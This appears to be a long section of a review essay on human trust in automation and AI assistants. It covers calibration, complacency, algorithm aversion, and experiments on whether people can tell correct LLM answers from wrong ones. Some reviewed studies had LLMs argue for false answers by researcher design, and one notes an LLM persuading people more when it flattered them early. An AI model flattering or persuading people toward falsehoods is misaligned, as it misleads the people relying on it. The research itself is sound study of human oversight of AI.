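### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also describe good trust as calibrated, meaning that a person's trust in a machine matches its capability. A nurse who thinks an alarm is right 80 per cent of the time overtrusts it if it is right only 60 per cent of the time.

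Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one alarm is right 50 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, but a nurse believes the figures are 70 and 80. The nurse's trust has poor resolution because it differs by only 10 points between alarms whose capability differs by 45.

Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity may trust a monitor's heart rate reading but doubt its oxygen reading. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, she doubts the oxygen reading more while the patient is moving and the sensor may be loose.

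Resolution and temporal specificity together come close to responsiveness, but they fall short of discrimination between single outputs.

The evidence on functional specificity is mixed. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar but independent ones. But *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes a later experiment in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar, independent systems more and trust them less. Lee and See suggest that specificity depends on what the display shows and what the operator is trying to do. This could explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested it on these two cases.

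### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is failing to monitor a machine because one assumes it is working. Automation bias is accepting the machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The two overlap, and both lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Automation bias also leads to errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation. Cancro and colleagues give the example of operators who trusted the targeting system of a Patriot missile battery and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

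Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied complacency in flight simulations. When people had several tasks besides watching highly reliable automation, they tended to overtrust it and were poor at detecting its failures. In a separate experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, people who only had to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Later experiments gave the same results as the multitask experiment with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults, which addresses possible objections that the original participants were inexperienced or that the faults came unrealistically often.

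One simple remedy was to have people briefly do the automated task themselves. In a further simulation, people did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle, and afterwards they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures than people who had left it on throughout.

A general attitude of complacency doesn't predict these failures well. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on their readiness to trust automation, then had them monitor a system of constant reliability. Those who scored as more complacent detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the less complacent detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. This is a single surprising result, but it counts against choosing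 sceptics as monitors.

Moray also questioned whether missed failures prove overtrust. Suppose a check takes one minute, a failure occurs once in 1,000 cycles, and missing it loses 200 minutes of production. Skipping the check loses an average of 0.2 minutes per cycle, while making it takes a full minute, so an operator who checks every cycle is wasting time. If a missed failure could sink a ship, checking every cycle could be justified. A researcher therefore needs to compare the time spent on checks with the expected harm from missed failures before calling an operator complacent.

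### Algorithm aversion

Other experiments found that people trusted automation too little. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated aid. People expected the aid to be good, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this wasn't warranted. The explanation doesn't seem to have made them better at judging when to rely on the aid.

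Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the problem algorithm aversion in 2015. In some of their experiments, people forecast how well business school students would do and chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

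People follow machines uncritically in some experiments and abandon them after a few mistakes in others, partly because the experiments differ in whether errors are visible. A busy operator who seldom looks at the engine display misses most of the automation's errors, so they don't lower her trust. Dietvorst's participants were shown the model's errors. The same person could easily be complacent in the simulator and averse in the forecasting task.

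Checking a system's output competes with a person's other tasks, and Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which a heavier workload led people to rely more on the system. A forecaster with plenty of time and only one decision to make doesn't face that pressure.

Trust in a machine also depends on what people compare it with. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an effect they called algorithm appreciation. People made estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then revised them after seeing advice. They revised their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. These participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and people without that experience in Dietvorst's experiments were also more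 willing to use the model.

Self-confidence, which Lee had measured in the pasteurisation plant, helps to explain the weaker preference. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, although it copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, errors by a navigation aid lowered trust more when drivers knew the city than when they didn't. Drivers who know the streets can see that a route is wrong and have a good alternative.

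Expertise has mixed effects on reliance, perhaps because researchers use the word for two kinds of experience. In one experiment that Lee and See review, pilots relied on automation more than students did, probably because they were used to it. But Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. Experts are often both familiar with a machine, which seems to encourage reliance, and confident in their own skill, which seems to discourage it.

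A machine's history also affects trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought an aid that had dropped from perfect to 80 per cent reliability was less reliable than one that had always been at 80 per cent. People also gave too little credit to aids that had improved. In a similar experiment by Pop and colleagues, one group saw reliability fall from 100 to 80 per cent, another saw it rise from 60 to 80, and a third saw it stay at 80. People with high expectations of automation responded more strongly to the changes. They adjusted their trust more appropriately than others when reliability rose, but not when it fell.

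Aversion isn't entirely specific to machines. *The dynamics of trust*, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, compared trust in automation with trust in human partners in two simulated plants. Lee and See explain that the "human" partner was the same automatic controller. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, but trust had a stronger effect on whether people delegated to the machine than to the supposed human.

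### Attempts to improve calibration

By 2022, researchers had run enough experiments on calibrating trust for Wischnewski and colleagues to review 96 publications. They found three ways of measuring calibration, and the most common is also the weakest. In this method, researchers give one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, then check that the first group reports more trust. Suppose people rate their trust at 95 out of 100 in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and at 85 in one that is right 50 per cent of the time. The experiment would count as a success, although the second group overtrusts its system by 35 points.

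Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability across several levels of reliability. This shows whether the two rise together, but the correlation can be high even if a person overreacts to every change. Others compare people's behaviour with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues let people inspect images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an aid, and gave credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could then calculate how many images a person should have delegated, so that delegating 18 might count as too many and 10 as too few. This is the most direct of the three methods, though someone may delegate 18 images out of laziness rather than trust.

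Showing people how reliable a system is at the moment has had some success in calibrating their trust. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only its overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from case to case. Wischnewski and colleagues report that the changing display improved calibration more. Cancro and colleagues point out that "confidence" in this experiment meant how closely the current case matched the aid's training data. In later work by Zhang and colleagues, it meant how often the system had been right in similar cases. A result for one measure may not hold for the other.

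Okamura and Yamada showed a warning only when a person was relying on the system too much or too little. People who got these warnings did better than people who saw the system's reliability all the time. But the method requires a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. In another of the reviewed experiments, unreliable cues about uncertainty led people to trust the system too much.

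People can also give more weight to what they see for themselves than to what they are told. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model whose stated accuracy varied. Stated accuracy affected trust, but its effect depended on how accurate the model was in use. In a later experiment by Rechkemmer and colleagues, people soon disregarded false reliability figures and went by what they observed.

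Such learning requires feedback. When Ventura and colleagues tested their skin cancer classifier in 2025, people's calibration did not improve over 15 cases, but they weren't told the correct diagnoses, so they probably had little chance to learn. The researchers also varied how they introduced the system, showing people no examples, confident examples, unconfident ones, or both. They told one group that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. Only this disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases.

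Explanations of a system's output are widely recommended, but they have a poor record. Wischnewski and colleagues found experiments in which explanations helped, others in which they had no effect, and one in which they helped only when the system was unreliable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more of a model's workings made them worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

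People who can judge a system's reliability more accurately don't always change how they use it. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

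All 96 publications in Wischnewski and colleagues' review reported laboratory or online experiments. Few recruited experts, and only two concerned medicine. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems across 1,156 articles. Most of the work was still exploratory, and inconsistent concepts made results hard to compare. Poor measurement may therefore partly explain the mixed record, along with poor remedies.

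### What does not carry over to chatbots

Most of the older aids did one job and gave advice in a fixed format, such as an alarm, a number or a setting for a pump. A researcher could count the errors and report that an aid was, for example, 80 per cent reliable. An LLM answers questions about tax, medicine and cooking in the same window and much the same tone, but its error rate varies by subject, so no single level of trust suits all its answers. Functional specificity required operators in the pasteurisation plant to keep track of two pumps and a heater, whereas it would require an LLM user to estimate reliability separately for every kind of question.

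Lee and See's three bases of trust are also harder to apply to chatbots. Performance is difficult to observe because a false sentence in a report doesn't set off an alarm or spoil a batch of milk. A general chatbot's purpose is too broad to rule out many uses. As for process, an LLM can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may also be wrong, like the appeal to the bath in the canoe puzzle. The pump controllers in the older experiments couldn't give operators reasons to keep using them, so those experiments can't show whether a good argument would have stopped trust from falling after an error. Experiments with repeated conversations can test this better.

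Benk and Sokol add that calibration needs a stable standard. A system that people consult about their plans may change what they want, and so change the standard they use to judge its advice.

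## Can readers tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones?

Someone reading a chatbot's answer often has only the text to judge it by. In experiments, lay readers have told right answers from wrong ones only somewhat better than chance. People do better when they already know the answer or can look it up. Experts can do quite well in their own field, but they still accept many errors.

### Judging from the text alone

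Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read AI answers with the models' default explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

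The readers' AUC, the chance that they put more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, was 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models. The researchers also calculated the models' own confidence, which users don't normally see. For an exam question, this was the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter rather than the others. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of "true". The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

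The explanations may have been part of the problem. For the exam questions, the model chose an answer before explaining it. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has chosen an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer, so a weak guess sounds as confident as solid knowledge.

An AUC is hard to compare with the acceptance rates that other experiments report. But if people's confidence in right answers and their confidence in wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width, it converts to $d'$, the measure of discrimination for acceptance rates:

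$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

The readers' $d'$ is 0.32 to 0.37, and the models' is 0.94 to 1.10. These figures assume idealised bell curves, so they are good only for rough comparisons.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that readers were even worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with a stronger model and harder questions. DeepSeek R1 answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from a notoriously difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The readers had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but seldom solve the problems. Half the answers they saw were wrong, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The 25 people who saw an answer with no explanation accepted 60.4 per cent of the correct answers and 54.2 per cent of the incorrect ones, a $d'$ of only 0.16.

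Medical answers are harder to score because many are neither simply right nor simply wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3 150 questions from HealthTap, an online forum where registered physicians answer questions from the public. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They then recruited 300 lay people for three experiments, using 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers from the forum's doctors.

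One question was whether lung-reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and described the usual treatment, a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A lay reader has no obvious way to tell which answer is better.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors'. They also said they were about as willing to follow the advice in the low-accuracy AI answers (3.85 out of 5) as in the high-accuracy ones (4.00).

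Shekar and colleagues stress that people found poor AI answers about as trustworthy as physicians' answers. But the physicians had typed short replies on a forum, averaging 47 words, and participants found these harder to understand than the AI's answers. One reply, about taping a football player's fingers, misspells "circulation". The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate a doctor who had examined them.

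Readers accepted 95 per cent of correct AI answers and 87 per cent of incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity, $d'$, of about 0.52 and a response bias, $c$, of about −1.39. They were somewhat sensitive to accuracy but strongly inclined to accept both kinds of answer.

Readers may have been better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than this result suggests. A low grade did not always mean that an answer was wrong, and readers made no mistake if they believed a low-graded answer that was acceptable. An answer could get a low grade with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes". The graders may also have been too harsh. Three of them graded the forum doctors' answers as well, knowing which were the AI's, and scored the AI's lower for accuracy. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference.

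### Explanations and expressions of doubt

If a model's own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, putting that confidence into words might help readers. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models present each answer in nine ways, with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none.

The more certain the wording was, the more people believed the answer. Longer explanations also raised belief, but they didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" could introduce an answer in which the model had little confidence.

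The researchers then used the ratings they had already collected to simulate an assistant whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording was "not sure" when the model's confidence was below a lower threshold, "sure" when it was above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" when it was in between. In those ratings, people's calibration and discrimination both came closer to the model's, for all three models.

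This is encouraging, but participants had no reason to think the wording was informative. Users of a real assistant might give the wording more weight once they found it reliable, or they might equally stop noticing it.

Wording that better matched the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those same questions. Learning that the model is unsure doesn't give readers the knowledge to answer the question themselves. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up, ask a colleague or leave the question blank, none of which the experiments allowed.

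Palod and colleagues compared kinds of explanation rather than statements of confidence. One group saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 people each also saw an explanation: the full reasoning, which is the long text DeepSeek R1 produces before it answers; a summary of that reasoning; an argument for the answer; or arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

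| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' data, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning helped at least as much as the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped. The full reasoning and the two-sided explanation differed mainly in response bias, as people who saw both sides were less likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

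Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could move it by ten points either way, and the order of the last four rows could easily change if the study were repeated. The one-sided argument is still worrying because participants accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. They also rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

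### Following advice and believing it

Many experiments record only whether people use an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people solved seven puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked how long the patch took to cover half the lake, many people think of 24 days, but the answer is 47.

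The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident rationale. These participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

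These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.62 and a $c$ of about −1.14. People could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but they had a very strong tendency to follow it either way. Shaw and Nave call this tendency "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

However, giving the same answer as the chatbot doesn't always mean believing its advice, because people may reach that answer on their own. This is especially likely with the faulty advice here, since the researchers chose errors that people tend to make unaided. Participants without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong.

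People can also follow advice that they doubt. If someone thinks the chatbot's answer is 45 per cent likely to be right and her own guess 30 per cent, she should use the chatbot's answer, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Such a choice was quite reasonable in this experiment, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people working alone were right 45.8 per cent of the time. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0 per cent when its advice was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. That averages about 51 per cent, so access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower accuracy overall. The strongly negative $c$ therefore reflects a lack of better alternatives as well as credulity.

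Two later experiments suggest that people's ability to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones varies considerably with the circumstances. The first had 485 participants, some of whom were given 30 seconds per puzzle. The second had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Experiment and group | Correct advice followed | Faulty advice followed | $d'$ | $c$ |
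|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Without extra pay or feedback, the later groups discriminated less well than the first group had, so 0.62 is probably a generous figure for these puzzles. The negative value under time pressure is too small to show that people preferred bad advice. (The difference between the timed and untimed groups could be chance.)

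Pay and feedback together raised $d'$ to about four times that of the comparison group. Participants received both, so the effect of each is unknown. The same participants did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, getting 64.2 per cent right compared with 42.4 per cent in the other group. This suggests that they caught more faulty advice mainly by working harder on the puzzles, rather than by reading the chatbot's replies more shrewdly.

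In the third experiment, people also reported how confident they were in each answer. They were no less confident after faulty advice than after correct advice.

### What prior knowledge contributes

As one would expect, Palod and colleagues found that people judged AI answers more accurately when they said they already knew the answer. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Among those who saw only DeepSeek R1's answer, people who said they knew the answer judged R1's correctly 80.0 per cent of the time. The other two groups did so 47.4 and 46.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The gap is large, although few people said they knew the answer.

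Knowing the subject in general seems to help less. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how well they would do on each exam topic on their own. Those who expected to get more than half the questions right had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference too small to mean much. People may have misjudged how well they would do, or a fair knowledge of history may not help much with a question about one particular treaty.

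In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants believed they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, particularly on subjects they knew. One looked for wording that seemed odd. These reports are weak evidence that people can spot errors, because participants could not report errors they hadn't noticed.

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with an AI assistant, and experts recognised and ignored its made-up claims more often than others did. The experts used it mainly to check what they already thought, while novices used it to learn the material and so relied on it most where they were least able to correct it.

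Experts distinguished correct AI answers from incorrect ones best in *EduPanel* (2026), where specialists reviewed the verdicts of three LLM agents that assess teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the correct verdicts and asked the experts how far they agreed with each. The AUC was 0.77, or a $d'$ of about 1.0. This $d'$ is about three times that of the lay readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and similar to that of the models' own confidence there. The experts still caught only 44 per cent of the planted errors, and they rejected 10 per cent of the correct verdicts. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors such a system makes itself.

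These experts seldom changed their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's verdict, revising 17 per cent when the AI was right and 21 per cent when it was wrong. A researcher who measured only how often they followed the AI would have seen almost no ability to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, although their stated agreement with the AI showed plenty.

Physicians did less well in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 written exam questions. They then saw the answer of an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

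Physicians switched to the assistant's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 35.4 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Treating these rates as acceptance of correct and incorrect advice gives a $d'$ of about 0.74 and a $c$ of almost exactly 0. Unlike the lay readers, the physicians had no general tendency to accept or reject advice.

Part of that $d'$ probably comes from the physicians' knowledge of their own limits. A physician who has answered wrongly is likely to be less sure of the answer, and so more willing to change it, whatever the assistant's reply looks like. In practice, this is as useful as spotting a flaw in the reply.

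The physicians' ability to tell the assistant's correct answers from its incorrect ones still did not make them more accurate than the assistant. In the published counts, there were 219 cases where only the physician or only the assistant was right at first. The assistant was right in 171 of these (78 per cent), while the physicians' final answers were right in 141 (64 per cent). Over all 736 decisions, the assistant was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, five percentage points more than the physicians who had its help. The physicians' judgement would have been better than simply following the assistant if the assistant had been weaker, or if wrongly giving up a correct diagnosis did much more harm than missing a correction.

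Training in the use of AI doesn't necessarily protect physicians from being misled by its errors. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed LLM suggestions made physicians with this training less accurate.

### What a chance to check contributes

A search engine can sometimes make up for a reader's lack of prior knowledge. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people in the United States rate the accuracy of answers to general questions on health, law and other subjects. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1 had produced a correct answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error for each question. Each participant saw nine questions, with three answers of each kind. One group saw only the answers, the second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search themselves. The table shows the average ratings,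 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Google results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Even without search results, people rated correct answers above incorrect ones, and they noticed major errors much more readily than minor ones. Search results roughly doubled the rating gap between correct answers and those with minor errors, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Search results raised ratings of correct answers only when people ran their own searches. Both groups saw equally relevant and accurate results, so people probably treat evidence differently when they find it themselves.

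These were good conditions for checking. About 91 per cent of the searches turned up at least one correct answer, and the third group had to upload a screenshot to prove they had searched. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with poor search results sometimes made worse decisions than they would have without searching. Even with good evidence, people rated answers with minor errors at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale.

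Readers' difficulty in catching minor errors may matter more as models improve. The best models of December 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, and make fewer mistakes on questions of this sort. If their remaining mistakes are mostly subtle, readers will find a larger share of them hard to catch. This is a guess, and testing it would require experiments with the newer models' own errors.

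Many assistants now supply sources with their answers, which makes checking quicker but less independent. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer. Overall, the assistant was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, compared with 65.8 per cent when they found none.

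Apparent support from a passage made physicians more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether or not it was right. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had started out right and saw no support for its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a passage did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Apparent support also raised the share of correct advice that physicians adopted, from 34.0 to 76.9 per cent.

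The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed supported. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But such a check could plausibly fail when it is most needed, because the assistant wrote its answer from the same passages that the physicians used to check it. A passage that misled the assistant could mislead the physician in the same way. A passage about the right disease and the right drug can seem to prove an answer without settling the question. Nahar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had Google results chosen for the question independently of the model's answer, so those results could contradict it.

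## Do people rely less on an AI assistant after it has been wrong?

Someone who can't judge a single answer might still learn, over many answers, how far to trust an assistant. In older experiments, people often stopped using a machine after seeing it make mistakes, but those machines couldn't argue for their answers. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn in the same way from conversations with an LLM. Participants became warier of an adviser that had been wrong, but only if the researchers showed them the correct answers.

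### What people learned from an adviser's record

Each participant first answered 30 questions like the canoe puzzle, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

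The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and 123, 128 and 420 psychology students at one American university. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third randomly assigned this feedback and gave some students a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer without any argument. The fourth recruited 386 adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All the decision-makers in it received feedback.

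The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the last round.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
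| 3: hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, an adviser's record made a large difference. Without it, the students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance.)

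The figures for the first two experiments are high partly because the last question was one the student felt very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence $c$ in their first answer would switch by chance with probability

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

Average confidence was about 0.21 in the first experiment, so roughly 40 per cent of students would have switched anyway. Still, 61 per cent is a lot for an adviser with four known errors. With only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because students can pick the other answer, but most of them didn't do so.

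The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser's influence. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it rather than gain it. This fits the first two experiments, where reliance was already around 90 per cent without feedback and had little room to rise. It fits the third less well, because feedback cut reliance on the bad adviser from 48 to 21 per cent but also raised reliance on the good one from 38 to 67 per cent. With about 50 students in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. People seem to gain trust as well as lose it when they start with a firm opinion of their own.

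But students who knew that their adviser had been right four times also gave up a correct answer on its advice far more often than students who knew nothing about its record.

Conversations were more persuasive than hints, at 42 per cent against 17 per cent overall. But when students got feedback, a good record also made bare hints more persuasive, so learning whom to trust doesn't seem to require rapport or argument. The students may have judged the adviser by its past reliability, much as they would a fuel gauge.

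This doesn't explain why the human advisers' record made little difference, even though participants knew it. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser's 65 per cent. The human advisers often had to defend answers they knew little about. Even when the assigned answer was correct, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may not give an adviser much credit for a correct answer that came with an explanation like that.

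The adviser's identity probably mattered less than its messages. Participants were not told whether their adviser was a person or an LLM, and those with a human adviser guessed at chance level. Mistaking the human for an AI made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded. But the human advisers were amateurs typing short messages, and a doctor or an accountant might well have done better.

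### When the truth was easier to argue

If false claims were harder to defend than true ones, people would have some protection against being misled, even without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an LLM disagreed with participants, who could not tell from its past record whether it was right. The LLM persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

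That advantage came almost entirely from people who were already sure of a correct answer. In the fitted model, it is about 1 percentage point for someone who starts out 50 per cent confident and 17 points for someone who starts out 90 per cent confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where the truth had almost no advantage. On these questions, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were also wrong.

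People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. The LLM also succeeded more often when it flattered people early on, though the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the flattery may not have been the cause.

Hints gave the truth no advantage, which suggests that something in the conversations exposed the false positions. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations (the correct answer is day nine). Without the conversations in which the model conceded, the pooled advantage of the truth falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence gets stronger.

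GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. It persuaded people 78 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 63 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, though that difference could be due to chance. For human advisers, the figures were 65 and 33 per cent. When an adviser argues badly for a falsehood, the listener has a warning that it may be wrong, and GPT-5 seems to have given fewer such warnings than people did.

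### Why doubts about an answer did not become doubts about the adviser

Students without feedback resisted many of the false claims in the early conversations. In the third experiment, they accepted 81 per cent of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48 per cent of the false ones. Yet by the last conversation, those whose adviser had always been wrong relied on it as much as the others.

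Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the adviser was unreliable. That is plausible, but the experiment's design allows a simpler explanation, which is that the two advisers seemed much alike to the students.

For each student, the researchers chose two early questions that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Students who used their own first answers to mark the advisers would have given each two out of four.

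Without feedback, students could tell the good adviser from the bad one only by their arguments, and a student who accepts a false argument counts it in the adviser's favour. Suppose students credited the adviser with a correct answer whenever they ended up agreeing with it. The good adviser would score 2 for the agreements and 2 × 0.81 for the disagreements, or about 3.6 out of 4. The bad one would score 2 + 2 × 0.48, or about 3.0. When students had feedback, the difference between scores of 4 and 0 changed their reliance by 46 points. At that rate, a difference of 0.66 would change it by about 8 points, while chance could move the result by about 20 points in groups of this size. The students may therefore have judged their advisers quite sensibly on what they knew, but changed their reliance too little for the experiment to detect.

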